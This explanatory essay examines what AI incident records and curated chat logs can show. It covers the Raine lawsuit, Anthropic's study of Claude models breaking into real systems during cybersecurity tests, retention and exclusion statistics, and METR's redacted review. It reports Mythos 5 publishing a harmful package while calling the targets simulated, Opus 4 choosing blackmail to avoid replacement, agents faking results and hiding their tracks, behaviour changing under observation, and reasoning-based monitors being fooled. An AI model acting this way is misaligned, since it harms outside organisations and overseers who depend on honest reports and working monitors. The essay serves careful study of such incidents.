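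The timing of the scores also matters. If the software scored each message as it arrived, as the complaint alleges, then OpenAI's systems contained a warning at the time. If somebody ran the messages through the software later, the scores would show only that it could have detected the danger. A flag would not prove in either case that an employee had read the conversation.

On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and access to emergency services. In its answer to the court that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that, in the full history, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken the terms of use, including its rules on age and bypassing safeguards.

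The 377 flags and the 100 referrals could both be correct, but neither number shows what effect a particular reply had. The answer after a flag may not have been harmful, and the referrals don't undo any harm another answer caused. To find out, somebody has to read the messages in order, including those that neither side has quoted.

OpenAI's terms are good evidence that it told minors to get permission, but weak evidence that minors did so or that the company expected them to. A court may still decide that a user's violation of the terms reduces OpenAI's liability.

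The court has not yet settled these questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge combined 13 cases, including the Raines', at the end of January to handle their shared evidence and legal issues together. The combined proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen lawsuits could grow to 50 or more, and that the litigation was expected to last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' leading lawyers by early August. The outcome may depend on how much of the logs the court can compel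 OpenAI to produce.

### The Claude models that left a test

The third case has much fuller records, and Anthropic changed its explanation after studying them further. It was testing how well Claude models could attack computer systems, using *capture-the-flag* exercises from an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, the model has to find hidden information on a fictional organisation's machine. A mistake in the set-up left the models connected to the real internet, and several of the models broke into real organisations' systems.

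The prompts falsely described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. They also lacked a rule about which systems were in bounds, which might have mattered. The transcripts show Claude reaching outside systems, but someone who read only the test's documents would have concluded that no such system could be at risk.

Those transcripts recorded the incidents, but nobody noticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

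The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Staff found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or roughly 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that there were no other obvious cases, but it depends on the initial scan catching the signs and on one Claude model correctly judging the behaviour of others.

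### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' *alignment*, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It gave weight to what the models wrote as they worked. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed the package. If the model believed this description, it was following its instructions in a situation that people had misdescribed to it.

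By September, after researchers had run experiments on the same transcripts, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

They first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in response to only about 1%. It could evidently recognise the signs, but when it also had the rest of the session in its context, it usually explained them away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

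Archaeologists can't rerun the events they study, but Anthropic could rerun part of this one. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%.

If the belief in a simulation had been driving the behaviour, weakening that belief should have reduced the behaviour, so the experiment is good evidence that the model's stated reason was not the whole explanation. The belief may still have mattered, because when the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route. In 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

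They also added a rule missing from the original prompts, a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that an agent may follow a fresh instruction and later act as if it had never received it, which is one possible reason Lemkin's freeze failed. However, Replit's agent was a different system, and nobody has published a similar experiment on it.

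The other models left their tests for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer written rule might have prevented that incident, but it might have done less for Mythos 5, which needed the rule repeated.

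An unreleased research model eventually identified its target as real and stopped on its own. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic partly because this model, the most recent, had behaved best. In the later experiments, however, the same model continued the attack in most reruns. If a model stops in one run out of five, an investigator with only one transcript has a 20% chance of seeing it stop, and couldn't tell from the transcript that this was unusual. A rare alarming outcome could be mistaken for typical behaviour in the same way.

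*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such events, warns that a bad action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned. When researchers have looked more closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found harmless explanations. But in Anthropic's investigation, a more worrying explanation replaced a fairly harmless one, so an investigator can't assume that either kind will hold up.

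The September account has weaknesses of its own. The reruns started partway through a session, so the model may have just continued what it was already doing. Another Claude model simulated some of the tools' replies, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them. That preference is surprising after July. In the company's own tests, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers it was told were private and in 13% of others, so its answers depended partly on who it was told would read them.

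Written reasoning can also mislead software. Anthropic tested new monitors that check sessions for reckless behaviour after they end, partly by reading the model's reasoning. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

Another incident partly tests the original explanation, because an accidental connection can't explain it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test of its own, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

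Anthropic ran the tests, owned the models and wrote both explanations, whereas in most disputes the other side replies to an inference. In its only public response in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Irregular said its own investigation was continuing and praised Anthropic's collaboration. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of that session. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. This is much more access than METR had at OpenAI.

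### How cases get into incident databases

Few incidents receive this much attention. Researchers who compare many incidents mostly use public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which take their cases from news articles. These collections contain short descriptions and categories, but not the activity logs, system details or tool records that Ezell and colleagues think investigators need.

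Incident collections can show that a kind of failure has happened and help check whether developers had anticipated it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research that used public databases to find gaps between the risks developers assume and the harms that occur. This is close to Deetz's method, with system cards as the written record and incidents as the refuse. The paper also warns that collecting incidents does not reduce risk alone, since somebody has to work out the causes.

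They are much less useful for estimating how common a failure is, because an incident has to get through several stages to be included:

recorded incidents = incidents × share noticed × share of those made public × share of those that journalists cover

Suppose that in one year chatbots give 1,000 customers a wrong refund and play a part in 10 serious injuries. If 0.1% of the refunds and half of the injuries reach a database, it will contain one refund and five injuries. Injuries would appear five times as common as wrong refunds, when refunds were actually a hundred times as common as injuries. The database would overstate injuries relative to refunds by a factor of 500, much as a rubbish heap overstates mugs relative to iron pots. That might suit someone who cares mainly about injuries, but it would mislead someone estimating how often chatbots make mistakes.

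The three cases became public by different routes. Lemkin had a large audience and posted about his lost data as it happened, whereas a student who lost a class project to the same fault would probably have complained to Replit and started again. The Raines filed a lawsuit, which put their allegations on the public record. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, which might never have become public without the company's announcement.

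Press attention can also distort the dates. Anthropic's incidents began in January 2026, but it announced them in July and September. A database that dated them by news coverage would show a sudden rise in the summer, when companies had started searching their old logs. On September 30, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Hearings like this lead to more articles and perhaps to more searches of old logs.

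Companies' private records have a different bias. The Decoder reports that a METR study published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or covering their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for the study. It could therefore include incidents that never interested a journalist, but only if a company had detected them. Finding an incident in both METR's study and a news database would be good evidence that it happened, but wouldn't show how many incidents were missing from both.

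Even a complete list of incidents could hide their causes, which are what an operator most needs to know. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database might record both as collisions that caused similar injuries, although an engineer would have to fix a different fault in each.

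## What can be learned when the logs are curated?

Anthropic could rerun the Mythos 5 session because it had kept the transcript. That is impossible for conversations a company deleted or never stored, and outsiders can't check those it left out of its published studies. *Curation* means choosing which records to keep, delete, summarise or show to outsiders, and it has affected nearly every figure on AI use that the public has seen.

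### From a midnight letter to a published percentage

Suppose the customer with the landlord problem had gone to a general chatbot instead of the furniture shop's assistant. The request would count towards a published percentage only if none of a series of deletions and exclusions removed the conversation.

A chat log normally contains only what the user sent and what the system returned. If a customer typed an angrier version of a letter and erased it before sending anything, or read the finished letter aloud to a friend, the log would not show it.

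Users may delete conversations, and they have more reason to delete those on some subjects than on others. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 conversations are about health scares, and users delete half of those but only 5% of the rest. The share about health scares then falls from 3% of the original conversations to 1.6% of those that remain.

Companies also delete records on a schedule. The table below combines the terms in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for individual users) and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (for businesses).

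| What happens to the conversation | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| A user deletes a ChatGPT or Claude chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal and some other reasons |
| A user chooses a temporary ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days |
| A Claude user allows training on chats | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity |
| A user rates one of Claude's answers | 5 years |
| Anthropic's safety software flags a chat | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the software's scores |
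| A business connects its own software to Claude | Up to 30 days by default |

Flagged conversations tend to stay in the logs longer than harmless ones. In a year-old archive of business traffic, most of the remaining conversations might be suspected violations, even if hardly any customers had broken a rule.

The scores that mark chats as probable violations can outlast the chats by five years. During that time, Anthropic might have a score but no chat to compare it with. Historians have the same problem with the "small things forgotten" that the Plymouth appraiser priced but did not list.

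A business can also arrange for the developer to store nothing, though the furniture shop might still keep its own log. According to Anthropic, these *zero data retention* agreements cover eligible APIs (connections through which other companies' software uses Claude) and Claude Code for large businesses, but not every product. If a firm's programmers work under such an agreement while their colleagues use the ordinary chat product, the developer might have only the colleagues' logs. A study of those logs would make the firm look less technical than it is.

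Anthropic tried to close this gap for its most capable models. From June 9, 2026, it kept their inputs and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic explained that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, as with the search-engine spam. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that businesses objected and the company dropped the requirement in less than three months.

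The previous month, OpenAI had announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which monitors conversations for misuse without keeping them. If it works, it will protect customers and catch some offenders, but later researchers will have no conversations to read.

### Who is missing from the usage studies

Researchers then leave out many of the conversations that survive. For OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. They excluded:

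- people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages
- people who gave their age as under 18
- conversations that users had deleted
- accounts that users had closed or OpenAI had banned
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- business, enterprise and education plans

Each exclusion removes a particular kind of use. The sample leaves out banned accounts, so it is a poor guide to how often people break OpenAI's rules. It also can't show how fifteen-year-olds use ChatGPT for homework, except for those who lied about their age.

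Software stripped identifying details from the remaining messages, and a language model sorted them into fixed categories. No researcher read the messages. The most detailed scheme had 333 categories, but any fixed scheme can hide unforeseen uses.

When the researchers compared occupations, their data partner refused to release any group with fewer than 100 users. In their example, 99 anaesthesiologists would be put under a broader heading such as "medical professionals" or in a suppressed category. If anaesthesiologists used ChatGPT in an unusual way, the results would not show it.

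OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the monthly figures that followed, which have most of the same exclusions. Each published number also includes a small random error, added for differential privacy. Readers who know the typical size of this error can allow for it, but allowing for people who opted out is much harder because nobody knows how they differ from everyone else.

A study can also extend its results to the excluded users without readers noticing. The 2025 study counted all messages from consumer accounts, about 2,627 million a day in June 2025, and used the sample to estimate that 716 million of them were for work. The total included people who had opted out of training, but the sample did not, so the estimate assumes that about the same share of their messages was for work as of everyone else's.

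The company then decides which results to publish. If a team calculates twenty figures and releases only the ten that make the product look useful, readers will get the wrong impression even if every published figure is correct.

### Accident, privacy or self-interest?

Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that gaps like these, which he called silences, enter history at four moments. People make some sources and not others, archivists assemble some of those sources, writers retrieve some of the facts in them, and later generations decide which of those facts were significant.

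Trouillot's best-known example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born officer in the Haitian Revolution. He resisted the authority of a rival commander, Henry Christophe, who had him killed. Christophe later became king and built a palace called Sans-Souci. Many writers traced its name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, and the officer almost disappeared from the history. Records of him had survived, but few people who wrote about the palace used them.

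The same thing could happen with AI logs. A company might have thousands of letters to landlords in its database but not mention them in any report. In Trouillot's account, this can happen without a censor. The engineer who chose what to log, the lawyer who set the deletion date and the economist who wrote the categories may all have had good reasons, and the letters could still be missing from the published results.

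Some losses are plainly accidental. OpenAI's researchers excluded everyone who used ChatGPT without logging in because their dataset had those messages only from March 2025, and including them would have made the earlier and later months hard to compare. The 100-user minimum protects privacy. Self-interest is harder to show, because a company is unlikely to admit hiding an embarrassing figure.

Removing conversations is less suspicious if the company made the rule before it saw the results and the rule doesn't depend on what the conversations contain. A 30-day limit on all business traffic removes flattering and unflattering conversations alike. Deleting a category after reading it is more suspicious. But Anthropic had a respectable reason for removing from the outside studies of Claude descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards.

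One rule can also serve several purposes. A company that refuses to hand over chats may be protecting both its users and its position in a lawsuit. We often can't tell which motive mattered more, but we can usually estimate how much the missing records could change the answer.

### How far can missing conversations change a percentage?

Suppose 40% of a chatbot's conversations are missing and 3% of the rest are about tenancy disputes. At one extreme, none of the missing conversations were about tenancy, and at the other, all of them were:

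lowest true share = (1 − missing share) × observed share = 0.6 × 3% = 1.8%

highest true share = lowest true share + missing share = 1.8% + 40% = 41.8%

The range is too wide to show how common tenancy questions are. But its lower end is very reliable as long as the records are genuine and the labels correct, however the company chose what to leave out. The surviving logs are enough to disprove a statement in the company's documents that fewer than 1% of conversations are about legal matters, but they can't confirm or disprove a statement that the figure is under 5%.

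Curated logs are better for disproving than for confirming a claim that a use is rare. Deetz's refuse had a similar limitation, since finding a broken wine glass was stronger evidence than finding none.

An analyst can narrow the range by making an assumption about the missing conversations. If they were at most three times as likely as the others to be about tenancy, the true share can't exceed 1.8% + 0.4 × 9%, or 5.4%. That limit is only a guess unless other evidence supports the assumption, such as a survey that asks people what they delete.

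Curated logs can show changes over time more reliably than levels. In OpenAI's study, the share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27% in a year. Suppose a quarter of all messages were missing from the sample in both years. The true share would then be between 35% and 60% in the first year and between 20% and 45% in the second. These ranges overlap, so in principle there may have been no fall. But then the missing messages would have had to change a great deal. Even if none of them were about work in the first year, about 60% would have to be about work in the second. That is possible, but it would be surprising among people whose main common feature is that they opted out or didn't log in.

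A change in the rules could produce a false trend more easily. Suppose the company began including people without accounts in March. Many of them probably ask one quick question and leave, so the work share might fall that month even though nobody had changed their habits.

To use these formulas, a reader needs to know how much is missing. The 2025 study describes people who used ChatGPT without logging in as a "minority share" of users, which could mean 2% or 45%. Its description of the sample doesn't include the number of people who opted out.

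### What it means to find nothing

Companies also report that they looked for something and didn't find it. Suppose an analyst reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no requests for help with a certain crime. If the true share of such requests were *p*, the chance of finding none would be:

(1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. A share much above that would probably have produced at least one case, so 0.03% is a reasonable upper limit. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives this limit as 3 divided by the number of conversations checked.

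For a chatbot with 50 million conversations a day, 0.03% is 15,000 a day, so a clean sample isn't strong evidence that nobody asks. The limit also holds only if the analyst would recognise every case. If a scanner read the conversations instead and caught only half of the cases, the limit would double to 0.06%.

More importantly, the limit applies only to conversations the analyst could have drawn. If 40% of the traffic came from businesses with zero-retention agreements, up to about 40.02% of all conversations (0.6 × 0.03% + 40%) could have involved the crime. That figure is implausible, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the sample. If the company banned everyone it caught committing the crime and then excluded banned accounts from the sample, finding zero cases is even less informative.

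### When models and people expect a reader

So far the problem has been missing records, but the surviving ones can also mislead if the behaviour in them changed because someone was watching.

Language models sometimes act differently when they suspect a test. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a staged office where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an employee. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written, so something else may have influenced both the belief and the blackmail. Opus 4 is now an old model, but the newer Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told its answer was private.

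The behaviour described in a system card comes largely from tests. If models behave better in tests than in use, the card will make them look safer than they are. Usage logs are better evidence, but they can have the same problem when a model treats real use as a test, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real organisations' computers as part of an exercise.

People also react to being observed. The households that knew about Rathje's sorters put out fewer alcohol containers. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that fewer people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after news broke in June 2013 that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. Looking up an article differs from confiding in a chatbot, so the effect on chat logs could be smaller or larger.

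Chatbot users can also ask embarrassing questions in a private mode, such as a temporary ChatGPT chat or Claude's incognito mode. Anthropic deletes a business user's incognito chats within 30 days unless its software flags them. The person still gets help, but the conversation is stored among the records that are deleted soonest. An analyst who saw only the saved chats might think people had lost interest in the subject.

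### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

A federal court in New York made the largest attempt to get around a company's curation in May 2025, when it ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers and authors had sued the company for copyright infringement. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was keeping deleted and temporary chats because of the order. Some users were shocked, and a post on X complaining that a judge might examine "deleted" chats drew more than a million views. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September.

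The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, they first asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business, education and API customers.

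A sample of 20 million conversations is more than enough to measure a common use. If 1% of them were about tenancy, the sampling error would be only about 0.004 percentage points. A sample of 120 million would reduce the error to less than 0.002 points, but that would make no practical difference.

The sample covers deleted chats much less well, because the preservation order took effect in May 2025, too late for most conversations that users had deleted in 2023 or 2024. Random sampling can't correct this gap, since it draws only from the conversations that survived.

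OpenAI later proposed to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Given only the matches, the publishers could have calculated what share of the chats matched, because they knew how many OpenAI had searched. But they could not have checked whether the search missed anything, such as an article that ChatGPT reproduced without naming the newspaper. They also could not have seen what people did in the other conversations.

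The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence. A random sample is well suited to testing that claim, because if ChatGPT reproduces articles only after unusual prompting, ordinary users' chats should contain very few copies.

Even a complete absence of copies would have needed some context, because OpenAI had at some point added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. In March 2026, Wang told the company to produce another 88 million outputs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Chats from after that date would show how well the filter worked, and the earlier ones would show what the model did without it. (She also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's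 journal, so Deetz's advice to set diaries aside for a while didn't apply here.)

OpenAI argued that the disclosure would invade its users' privacy. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang answered that OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk, because it would remove their identities and a protective order would restrict who could see the chats. These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. If a letter mentions a flooded kitchen in a named street, a neighbour can recognise the writer even after the name is removed.

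Under the protective order, the publishers' lawyers and experts can study the chats, but the public will probably see only the examples and totals that one side or the other uses in court. The court removed OpenAI's control over which chats were selected, but the parties may introduce a new selection bias because each has an interest in what it quotes.

### Donated chats and public links

Data donation intrudes on privacy much less because people agree to it. But the donors can be a small and unusual group, like the 52 people in Cheng and colleagues' study.

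Many conversations also include people who haven't consented to sharing them, such as the landlord named in the customer's letter about the flat. Donated logs still lack any chats that people deleted earlier, and people may remove a few more before they donate.

Links that users had made public gave outsiders the text of conversations, which neither OpenAI's study nor most donations provide. The Washington Post downloaded 93,268 shared ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive and focused on 47,000 in English from June 2024 onwards. People read and classified a random sample of 500, for which the Post gives a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points, and a model classified 2,000.

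That margin covers only the sampling error from drawing those 500 chats from the 47,000. Reading another 10,000 shared chats would shrink that error, but it would not reduce the bias from studying only chats that people chose to share, and that bias could be far larger.

This route probably intrudes on privacy more than any of the others. Someone who shared a link with a sister or a colleague may not have expected the Internet Archive to copy it, let alone a newspaper to analyse it. A researcher can reduce the harm by publishing totals instead of quotations, but then readers have to trust the researcher's classification, much as they have to trust a company's.

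### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have also begun to let outside evaluators see records that the public can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would look at the evidence and publish their conclusions.

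METR's first large report after this announcement was about how AI systems are speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, a use of AI that no study of customers' chats could reveal. Its staff saw computing budgets, training metrics, test scores of unreleased models and internal forecasts, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

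Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what METR describes as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

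That table makes the report more useful than one that has the same gaps but doesn't mention them. Deetz was similarly open about what the plough had destroyed at the Allerton house. But METR's readers still can't assess the missing evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence does. METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

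METR's access exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

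The public sentence was probably true as a best estimate. But a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was confident the factor was below 2, and the private report expressed no such confidence. The distinction mattered because the factor was relevant to the company's warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

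Brinsa's account doesn't establish why Anthropic left out the uncertainty. Anthropic may have wanted to reassure readers, or just to keep the sentence short. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the omission by reading the published report.

Critics doubt that invited evaluators can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR still contradicted Anthropic's report in public. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with vague questions. These criticisms are good evidence that METR isn't just telling Anthropic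 what it wants to hear, but we can't tell from them what it would do if a harsher finding might lead Anthropic to withdraw the access METR depends on.

A report can also avoid heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided information about the AI agents they use internally. METR states that, except in cases it marks in the report, none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. Both reports intrude little on ordinary users' privacy because the evidence was mainly about the companies' own work.

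### What European law can require

A government can demand logs without waiting for a company to offer them. The European Union's AI Act will require certain "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that supply and use these systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not yet taken effect, so they have produced no evidence.

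The Act's logging rules will mainly prevent records from disappearing. Regulators will be able to ask for the logs, but the Act doesn't require companies to publish them. Many systems also fall outside the high-risk categories, probably including the furniture shop's assistant. The people who lose privacy include some, such as job applicants, who may not know that an AI system has a file on them.

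The European Commission can already demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. An evaluation would show how a model responds to an official, not how the public has used it. To learn about public use, the Commission would also have to request usage data, and it would have to keep trade secrets in that data confidential.

### How much should stay closed?

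One reason to curate the logs is to protect customers. A letter drafted in a chat at midnight might include the writer's address, rent, illness and row with a neighbour. Millions of people have written things like this because they expected no stranger to read them. Publishing every chat would harm these people, and the logs would then become less informative because everyone would write more carefully.

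Some secrecy also protects people who never used the system, as when Anthropic withheld ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's reason for the METR redactions is similar, if one accepts that faster progress by its competitors would be dangerous. The argument is convenient for Anthropic because the same secrecy protects its commercial lead, but that doesn't make it wrong. And without a right to redact, Anthropic might have refused METR access.

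Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, makes the opposite case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Competing companies, which find it hard to share such details privately, could then learn which safety measures work. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which is difficult when they see only a conclusion.

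This last benefit seems especially important when a company chooses who evaluates it. METR could criticise the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report because it could see what the survey had asked and how few people had answered. Readers can't examine METR's redacted evidence this way. Cotra accepts that complete openness isn't possible, and notes that METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

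The two sides disagree mostly about internal evidence and the text of conversations. Neither side has a good reason to withhold the number of conversations that a study left out. Publishing it wouldn't identify a customer, help anyone bypass a filter or speed up a competitor. If OpenAI reported that its exclusions had removed 10% of consumer messages in June 2025, a reader could work out that between about 25% and 35% of all consumer messages that month were for work, without seeing any chats.
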